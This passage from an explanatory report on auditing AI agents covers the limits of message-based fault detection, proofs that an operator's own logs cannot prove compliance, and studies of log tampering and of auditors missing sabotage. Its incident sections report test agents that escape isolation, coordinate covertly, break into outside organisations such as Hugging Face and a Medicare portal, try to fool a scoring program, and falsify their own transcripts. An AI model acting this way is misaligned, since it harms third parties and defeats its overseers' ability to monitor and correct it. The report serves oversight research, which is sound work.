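The cleanup script's deletions are non-observable in this sense. The messages are the same whether the script deleted only old project files or also deleted the other team's 12. An agent has no complete reference program, so "every node is correct" has to mean here that the agent complied with the policy. In the paper's model, each node has a "terminal", meaning any local input or output that others cannot observe remotely. A web server may do little of importance at its terminal, but an agent's terminal can include a company's files and a robot arm.

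The proof assumes that the only available evidence concerns messages sent and received. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that their results may not apply where other evidence exists. For example, a reliable deletion record from the file server could make the same deletions provable.

Omission faults can be detected, but this takes more messages than detecting commission faults. Suppose up to f nodes may be faulty. To catch commission faults, the system can send a copy of each message to f + 1 checkers, at least one of which must be correct, for a total of f + 2 messages including the original delivery. To catch omissions, each checker must also forward the message to its destination and receive a reply, which brings the total to 3f + 4. When f is 3, the totals are 5 and 13. A commission fault can also be proved with at most two signed messages, while a detected omission remains only a suspicion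 because the missing message may still arrive.

*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, by Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that without timing bounds, every accusation that can never be withdrawn must rest on a commission fault. The paper divides these faults into equivocation, where a node sends messages that conflict with each other, and evasion, where a node sends a message without first receiving what it needed to receive. B's two signed logs were an equivocation, and the conflicting signatures were enough to prove it. Evasion is harder to prove. If an agent may order a payment only after receiving approval, a bank that never sees approvals cannot tell an unapproved order from an approved one. The paper's remedy is to attach the earlier message to the later one, so that the bank can see when an order lacks approval. The attachments grow long when each message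 depends on a long series of others.

### Harm outside the protocol

Haeberlen and colleagues write that a fault no correct node can observe is "of little practical relevance", because the correct nodes see the faulty ones behaving as if they were correct.

Relying on observed messages is reasonable if everyone who can be harmed runs a node and can be harmed only through messages. In the email system that Haeberlen and colleagues tested, a user whose stored message had disappeared would request it through a node, and a false reply would be evidence of the fault. A fault that never affected these replies would not harm the user.

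The other team in the cleanup case has no such position. It never exchanged messages with the agent, and the agent did not need its cooperation to delete the team's files. A warehouse worker standing beside a robot arm is even further outside the protocol. The correct nodes detect nothing wrong, even though the files are gone and the worker may be injured.

The company could bring some of these victims into the protocol. If the file server took part, signing and logging every request it received, each deletion would be a message to a correct node. This would work for files and accounts on servers the company controls, but not for a bystander or an outside service that has no reason to run the protocol.

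A victim's complaint can tell the auditor about a fault that the nodes could not observe, and can start an investigation that no witness would have started. The other team, for example, will eventually look for its files and complain that 12 are missing. But that complaint, if true, shows only that the files are missing. A colleague may have deleted them, or another program may have moved them.

The complaint also does not count as evidence in PeerReview's sense, which requires either a checkable proof or an unanswered challenge. The agent's operator can answer any challenge by producing the log, which has no missing entries and replays correctly. The auditor can still learn from the complaint which files to ask about and roughly when they disappeared. A backup from the evening before might narrow the time to a few hours, but the auditor would need further records to connect the loss to the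 agent.

Complaints may also come late. The other team will notice the deletions when it next needs the files, which could be months away. The owner of the document that the script uploaded still has the original, so they may never notice the upload or complain. Nodes also discard old logs to save space. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping entries for at least some months, and acknowledge that a fault can go undetected if evidence surfaces after that. If a company kept its logs for six months and the other team opened its folder nine months after the deletions, the auditor would have no log to check the complaint against.

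The result in Civit and colleagues has the same limit. They prove that whenever a protocol's safety fails, more nodes have committed commission faults than the protocol was built to tolerate, so there are always faulty nodes to expose. They define a safety failure by the outputs of the correct nodes, for instance when two of them reach different decisions in a protocol that requires agreement. The loss of a bystander's files does not meet this definition, so the theorem does not guarantee any evidence of it.

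### Why the agent's own log cannot support compliance

Operators more often want an auditor to confirm that there was no fault than to find one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines what records such a confirmation needs. For the cleanup agent, the claim to confirm might be "in March, the document agent deleted no file belonging to another team".

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a file server run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records. An approval that such a writer records from a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own. A world is a possible history of the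 period, including all its records, that fits these assumptions.

An auditor applies a rule that reads some of the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Zhao and colleagues then prove what may be called the same-records lemma:

*If a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule returns "undecidable" in both.*

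The records are the same in the world where the claim is true and the world where it is false, so the rule must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the claim is false and "contradicted" would be wrong if it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

The two histories of the cleanup script are a pair of such worlds, because the log is the same in both. The reasoning resembles Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's proof about non-observable faults, but their detector must either accuse or not accuse, while the auditor in Zhao and colleagues' model can also decline to decide.

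The coverage corollary extends the lemma from one pair of worlds to a class of audits. If, in every world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record that the rule reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". This condition always holds when the rule reads only the audited party's records.

In any world where the claim is false, "supported" would be an error. If the claim is true, we can construct a second world by adding a violating action that the audited party leaves out of its log. The rule has the same records as input in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second. By the lemma, the verdict must be "undecidable".

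The coverage corollary goes further than Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields, which concerns steps that the log contains but describes in too little detail. An operator could fix that problem by recording the path and owner of every file deletion the harness carries out. The corollary would still apply, because the agent might have deleted another file in a way the harness did not record.

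The paper's third corollary shows that, under the same premise, the two worlds remain indistinguishable even if the log has signatures, a hash chain and a checkpoint (a fingerprint of the log that an outside party keeps). This is because an action that nobody entered in the log alters none of them.

It also follows that a sound rule cannot return "supported" if a policy requires a person to approve each action, along with details such as its recipient, and no independent record shows that approval for some action. The audited party's own note that someone clicked "approve" would look the same even if nobody had.

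None of this contradicts PeerReview's guarantees. A correct node keeps a signed copy of each message it receives, and that copy is an independent record in Zhao and colleagues' sense. The coverage corollary's premise therefore fails for these messages, and an auditor who has collected the correct nodes' evidence may be able to support a claim about the messages. No such copy exists for actions that no correct node receives as messages.

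### One violation is enough to refute

The claim about March covers every deletion the agent made, so a single counterexample refutes it. If the file server's record shows that the agent deleted another team's budget file on 6 March, the auditor can return "contradicted" even if most of the other records are missing.

The agent's own log can sometimes refute the claim too. Under the model's assumptions, the audited party never records an action it did not take, so a logged deletion that includes the path and the true owner would be enough. A log without such an entry could not support the claim, so an operator's log can be stronger evidence against the operator than in its favor.

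Some refutations need more than one record. If the policy allows only deletions that a person has approved, a violation is a deletion without an approval. Zhao and colleagues prove that "contradicted" is then correct if the records show the deletion and a complete record of approvals contains none that covers it. If part of the approval record has been lost, that part may have contained the approval.

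To support a claim that an agent complied, an auditor needs records that would have shown any violation, including one nobody suspects. A file server's log could provide such records if every deletion had to pass through that server and the log was complete for March. The auditor would also have to confirm that each recorded deletion complied. Zhao and colleagues say that the corollaries give only necessary conditions. An independent record is not enough if the agent can act by a route that avoids it.

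### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption that an audited party never invents entries is the easiest to doubt. Dai and colleagues made a harness insert sentences that its model had not written, and Zhao and colleagues cite the experiment. Dropping the assumption does not make the operator's log more conclusive, because more possible worlds then fit the same records. It also weakens refutation, since an entry that shows a violation might come from a defective harness. The auditor would want another record before accusing anyone.

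The model also treats the agent and its operators as one party, which fits cases where an operator is defending its own conduct. When an operator is investigating its own agent, the agent may have no access to the harness's log, which would make the log independent of the agent. The operator can then rely on the log for calls that must pass through the harness, but not for what a script did after the harness started it.

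Records from independent writers can also be unreliable. A file server may attribute a deletion to a shared account, or its administrator may help the team under audit. The assumption about approvals is less reliable for agents that work inside a person's signed-in browser, because the agent may be able to click the approval button itself. The server would then accurately record an approval from that account even though no person gave it.

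Another objection is that soundness is too strict. Under the lemma, a far-fetched world counts as much as a likely one, and a sound rule must never be wrong. Financial auditors work with samples and accept some risk of error, but Zhao and colleagues leave sampling out of their method. An auditor might reasonably argue that repeated violations are unlikely if a log that usually records deletions contains no improper ones. Whether that argument works depends on why the log misses some deletions.

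### Three harmful actions and one unlogged channel

A calculation with invented numbers, which comes from none of these papers, shows the difference. Suppose a log records each harmful action with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An agent that takes three harmful actions escapes the log entirely with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in 1,000 times. With 12 harmful deletions, the figure falls to one in a trillion. If misses were really independent, an empty log would be strong evidence against a long series of violations, though a single violation would still escape one time in ten.

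Now suppose that all three actions go through one unlogged channel, such as a script whose file operations the harness does not record. The log would then omit all three every time, for the same reason, and it would also omit all 12 deletions.

An auditor cannot tell from the average recording rate which case applies. An agent might use a file tool that the harness logs perfectly for 90% of its tasks, and scripts whose actions the harness never logs for the other 10%. If each task involves the same number of actions, the log still records 90% of all actions. But if three harmful actions occur in one randomly chosen task, the probability that all three go unrecorded is 0.1, which is 100 times the earlier figure. More harmful actions in the same task would not lower this probability. If the agent habitually used scripts for bulk deletions, harmful deletions would go unrecorded even more often,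 and an attacker who knew that scripts were not logged would choose to use them.

An overall coverage figure is therefore a poor basis for an auditor's confidence. Testing each channel separately with harmless actions, and checking which actions reach the log, would be more informative. Such tests can find a channel whose actions never reach the log, but only if someone has thought to test that channel.

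### The five gaps under a message audit

A well-equipped message auditor would have the harness's signed log and signed copies of messages from the model's provider and any outside tool providers. Even this auditor can reliably detect only one of the five kinds of gap, and only under certain conditions.

| Gap | What the messages can reveal |
|---|---|
| A logged call whose effects nobody recorded | The call, but not its effects, unless a later message reflects them |
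| An action outside the recorded path | Nothing, unless the action sends a message to a correct participant |
| Influence between agents through shared files | A possible link, if both logs contain the file's name or contents |
| A physical effect | The controller's report, but not whether it is true |
| An entry that the harness dropped or altered | A conflict, if a correct counterpart kept a signed copy of the original |

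If cleanup.py starts a second agent program that sends its requests to a model provider that takes part in the protocol, the provider will hold signed copies of them, and an auditor who asks for everything sent under the company's account could find the overnight session. If the program instead runs a model on the company's own machine, no outside party receives its requests.

If one agent's logged upload matches another's logged download, an auditor can conclude that the second agent had access to the first agent's text, but not that the text changed what the second agent did. If a script read or wrote the file, the upload or download may be missing from the log.

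Of the gaps in a log, PeerReview's signatures best address dropped or altered entries, but the result depends on where the change happened. Suppose a local tool returns a warning that 12 files belong to another team. If the harness sends the full warning to the model and removes it only from the saved log, the model provider's copy will contradict the log. If the harness removes the warning before sending the output to the model, the provider's copy will match the log, and no message outside the harness will contain the warning.

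## How unlogged or unread harm came to light in real incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing or training had broken into other organizations' computers. For each case, the accounts published since then establish what the agents did, which record first showed it, who held that record, and how long discovery took.

The cases also involve two failures that need different remedies. Harm is unlogged if the operator's records don't contain it, like the file deletions in the cleanup case, and unread if it is in the records but nobody has looked at them. An operator can deal with unlogged harm by recording more, but that doesn't help with unread harm and may make the problem worse by giving reviewers more to read.

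### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

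OpenAI also let researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were using an improvised message board. They left their messages in a shared internal store of software packages. In under a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were pooling ways to fool the program that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

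Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its production systems, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. But Hugging Face could not tell from these records whose agents they were, and it still did not know when it announced the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

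OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face when it contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, which was not part of the attack. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own records alone. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first theft of data, and only because its agents' other activity had triggered the alert.

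### The warnings before the attack

By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for two months. On 12 May, an agent left a note in the package store asking others to upload a file it needed. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the resulting message board and agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline on 5 July and made repairs. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.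 Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert of 27 June is the clearest example. A tool recorded the activity, and people read the alert and correctly identified its source. But they misjudged how serious it was, and what they knew did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from restarting.

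### What the investigators had and what was missing

METR spent six days at OpenAI, where it could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. Its two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that had touched the main board and added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates.

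To estimate how much the transcripts were missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because an agent's container, the enclosed environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state and the transcript had lost the latest steps. Each reset removes a run of consecutive actions, so these losses are not independent of one another.

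Other gaps were harder to measure. The copy of the board did not include agents' communications through other parts of the package store or through outside services. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the action times. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

OpenAI switched to a new package store on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old store's storage, but METR saw no board messages and only one transcript from before the switch. The copy of the later board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems to delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way but could not rule it out.

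The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a tool call look different from what actually ran. In one, the agent seems to run a command that prints the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. These agents changed tool calls on purpose, unlike the accidental changes in transit that Yang and colleagues had found. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test with the preparations visible in the same transcript, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

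OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and took those transcripts to be the real record. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read some other log. Until OpenAI explains the difference, an auditor can reasonably rely on these transcripts for the general course of events, but should check any single tool output against a second record before relying on it.

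### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

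OpenAI's own record of the agent's run revealed the breach, but nobody recognized what it contained until the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review past runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. The email went unread for a day and a half, until staff made their daily check of the inbox on 11 September. In all, the agency went 83 days without a warning.

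OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

Services Australia had logs, and its staff went through them in September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. It's unclear whether the logs had contained a recognizable sign of the intrusion since June or became useful only once staff knew what to look for. The agency needed better alerts in the first case and to record more in the second.

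### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the models had breached a total of three organizations. The earliest of the six was in April.

In all three incidents, the model's task was to find secret information by breaking into a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry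 for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic discovered the incidents by reading its test transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, found suspicious runs the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest evidence had been in the transcripts for roughly three to four months. On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify the affected organizations but at first could reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it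 only from its own review.

Transcripts of this kind of test are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack something. An attack on a real company looks much like an attack on a fictional one, especially when the model's written reasoning describes everything as a simulation, so the reader has to check where the connections went. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly.

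### Which harm was unlogged

Most of the harm in these incidents was logged but unread. Both companies had transcripts that showed their agents attacking outside systems, and they found further cases by going back through the transcripts. A smaller share of the harm was unlogged, and METR could identify it mainly by comparing records. The table lists the main failures and the remedy each would need.

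| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic had transcripts of the break-ins but did not examine them in time | Unread | Review runs while they are under way |
| OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue | Read, but misjudged | Set rules for when to stop a run and whom to tell |
| Container resets removed steps from transcripts | Unlogged | Keep a copy that a reset cannot affect |
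| Agents made transcripts show false tool calls or outputs | Unlogged, behind a false entry | Record the action somewhere the agent cannot change |
| OpenAI's replacement of the package store erased the old board | Logged, then removed from use | Preserve the old data and give it to investigators |

A single action can belong in more than one row. If an agent attacked Hugging Face with a command that its transcript misreported, Hugging Face's logs could contain the attack even though OpenAI's transcript didn't. Whether harm counts as unlogged depends on whose records an auditor can see. A message auditor at OpenAI would have had the agents' transcripts, while Hugging Face had the records of the attack's effects.

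### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Before July, OpenAI had other models read its agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it focused on internal coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

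The new rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring. In June, the responders had good information but let the run continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they had a conclusive reason not to. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for.

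Models that read logs can also misread them. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze most of the transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-looking description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found other mistakes too, and could not rule out that the model had sometimes misled it on purpose. A company that uses models to read its logs still needs people to check some of the results, including runs that the models judged harmless.

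OpenAI's other changes address unlogged harm. It is adding sensors to the machines that run its agents and setting a common minimum for records of network traffic, access rights and changes to its systems. The sensors also need protection from the agents, because an agent with sensor credentials might be able to interfere with the record of its own actions. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

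In its July post, Anthropic said it would expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside vendors more rigorously. The post gives no target for how quickly anyone should respond to an alert.

By October, OpenAI could point to a faster response. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company now monitored models in real time during tests and had an alarm for unauthorized internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days, although it's unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or its discovery. Kwon also said that OpenAI would now notify affected organizations before it fully understood an incident.

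Reading old records is expensive. Information Age reports that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than US$500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### Why the known cases are not typical

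These incidents are a selected sample. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, but has publicly described only a few in any detail. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. People outside the companies found other traces. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays a report that agents trying to cheat on a test had left messages for one another on public wikis and text-storage sites.

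The disclosed cases are also connected. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic began its own review because OpenAI disclosed that attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, all of these breaches might have stayed hidden longer.

The companies searched by reviewing old transcripts, which can reveal unread harm but will usually miss anything the transcripts omit. Finding mostly unread harm this way is therefore weak evidence that unlogged harm is rare. Both companies had also kept detailed transcripts of their tests, often including the models' reasoning. A business that runs a coding agent with log export switched off, or with prompts and tool arguments redacted, would have much less to review.

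## Checking the agent's log against an outside record

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their agents' break-ins by going back through transcripts. That works only if the transcripts are accurate, and METR found dozens in which an agent had made a tool call look different from what ran. An auditor who arrives after the event usually has only the harness's log. Dai and colleagues tested whether such an auditor can check the log, first using the log alone and then using a second record that the harness did not write.

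### What harnesses keep for an outsider

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three of the frameworks keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other 13 keep nothing similar. One of the three adds a checksum, but the framework computes that too, so it protects no better than the hash chain on aider's log, which verified in all 28 falsified runs.

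A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last, which concerned aider. Human reviewers rechecked only the disputed verdict and sided with the first model. The sample leaves out closed products such as Claude Code, so some commercial services may do better.

Unmodified SWE-agent often left refused tool calls out of its log. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread over 19 runs, are missing from the saved logs. SWE-agent had refused 21 of these because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because they contained an argument SWE-agent does not accept, while the other two are unexplained.

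Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a log alone whether it is one of the 33.

### What readers get from the log alone

To measure what a reader can learn, the team ran the five harnesses on 14 coding tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs from open-source projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. This gave 140 logs.

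The readers were Sonnet 5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and panels of human volunteers. Along with the log, they received the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. They had to name the bug the agent had worked on and quote their evidence.

In a separate test, readers had to say whether anyone had altered a log. The team removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 logs. It kept refining the changes until Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one, so cruder tampering should be easier to notice.

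| Reader | Named the bug | Evidence beyond the agent's own words, as measured | The same, by the reader's own account | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panels | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

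The log helps a reader find the bug. With only the final code, the models named it in 17% of runs or fewer. But the two outside items account for part of the success, because Sonnet 5 named the bug in 64% of runs with those items and no log. Naming the bug is easier than reconstructing what the agent did. When the models listed the agent's steps, they typically recovered only 33% to 40% of its distinct actions on the task's files, although they rarely invented any.

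The middle columns of the table cover the evidence that readers quoted. A mechanical rule traced each quotation to its author. In one log, a tool output listed a test file as unchanged, and the model then wrote "All checks pass". Only the tool output counts as evidence beyond the agent's own words. This standard is lenient, because the harness that logged the model's sentence also logged the tool output.

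Even so, the three models overrated their evidence by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Before the runs with GPT-5.5, the team predicted that Sonnet 5's gap in those runs would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on the model's own rating of how well the log supports its answer.

A flag's usefulness depends on which model reads the log. Sonnet 5 flagged altered logs about nine times as often as clean ones, so its flags are worth following up. But it missed half of the alterations, so a log it passes may still be false. Gemini caught more alterations, but it flagged altered logs only twice as often as clean ones.

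Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The team asked Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek directly whether aider's logs were faithful. Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones. When aider had added a false sentence saying that every test passed, Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs, probably because they contained no output from those tests. DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14, the same number as among the faithful logs. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the false sentence as the agent's report in all 14 cases.

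### Auditors looking for sabotage

Readers might do better with more time, richer material and better tools. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave auditors all three in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They studied the risk that an AI system doing safety research would deliberately corrupt the results. Current models cannot yet do all such research alone, so a human researcher played the dishonest system.

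The researcher carried out ten projects honestly, then repeated nine of them with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion. The researcher did this twice for three of the nine, which gave 10 honest and 12 sabotaged projects. Twenty-five people then did 104 audits, each of a single project. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time and received the final report, the code and results, a log of file changes and terminal commands, and two reviews written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI tools and rerun experiments. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

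The auditors barely distinguished sabotaged projects from honest ones. When an audit of a sabotaged project was paired at random with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project drew more suspicion 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In each audit, the auditors also estimated the probability of sabotage. Their average squared error would have been slightly lower if they had answered 50% every time.

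Finding the actual flaws was even harder. The researcher had planted 33, and most projects contained several. When auditors had the chance to find a flaw, they fully identified it 17% of the time and missed it completely 74% of the time. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any human auditor.

The best models scored higher than the people. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked sabotaged projects above honest ones in 73% of comparisons and fully identified 32% of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra ranked them correctly in 74% of comparisons and fully identified 26% of the flaws. There were so few projects that the intervals for the models' advantage over people include zero. The comparison is also uneven. The people had help from AI, could run experiments and learned the truth after each audit, while the models had none of these. But Fable 5.1 and Astra are newer than any model the people could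 use.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Shenoy and colleagues counted an audit as a flag when the auditor put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more. Auditors flagged sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones.

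Three 30-minute audits by different people together earned 39% of the available credit for identifying the most important flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit. The 39% is only achievable if someone can pick out the correct diagnosis from all the suggestions, and the auditors' confidence was a poor guide to which one was correct. A saboteur who can choose when to act may also be harder to catch. In the two cases the researcher expected to be hardest to audit, no person or model identified any flaw, even partly.

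The log left out the researcher's private reasoning and conversations with coding agents, and it kept only the final version of some large files. In rare cases, it also lost some actions because of technical failures. Auditors were instructed that known logging failures and gaps between sessions did not count as sabotage. That was true in this study, but a real saboteur could use such a gap to hide work.

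These gaps probably do not explain the poor scores, since the researcher carried out the sabotage in the logged environment. The log was already close to an outside record because the environment wrote it. The auditors had most of the evidence and had to judge whether a research decision was sabotage, an honest mistake or a reasonable shortcut. A second record would not settle that question, but it can help with the narrower one of whether the log matches what happened.

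### Writing a second record and comparing it with the log

A harness must send requests to a model, start programs and change files, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues record these events from outside the harness, at two boundaries.

A logging proxy at the model boundary forwards and copies every request to the model and every reply. At the environment boundary, the sandbox (the enclosed system the harness runs in) records every process that starts and every file that changes. The team later added each process's exit code to this record. Another small program copies the harness's log as it is written, so that later edits to the log can be detected.

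The outside record has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash. But the record is useful against a dishonest harness because the harness does not write it. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the sandbox enforced this separation. The harness could not write entries in the name of the program that recorded the two boundaries, and its only network connection led to the proxy. No connection to anywhere else succeeded in any of the runs.

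The comparison starts by splitting the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. A program then runs two checks:

1. It looks in the log for each unit in the outside record. A unit that is missing from the log is an omission.
2. It looks in the outside record for each unit in the log, word for word. A unit that is missing from the outside record is a fabrication or a rewrite.

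| Case | Outside record | Harness's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent refuses a reply | A reply with three tool calls | No such reply | Omission |
| Aider adds a false sentence | Nothing after the model's reply | A claim that every test passes | Fabrication |
| Someone edits a test result | "FAILED" | "PASSED" | Rewrite |

These checks don't require anyone to judge whether an entry looks plausible, which is the judgment the readers got wrong. But the second check needs exceptions, because a harness may legitimately log text that never passes through the proxy. For example, if a run ends just after a tool returns its output, the harness logs the output but never sends it to the model. The exceptions depend on a unit's position in the log or its relation to the recorded traffic, never on its wording. Otherwise a harness could get a false entry accepted by including the right phrase.

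### How many alterations the comparison finds

The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in the logs that aider had falsified, but the test was easy because the team knew what to look for.

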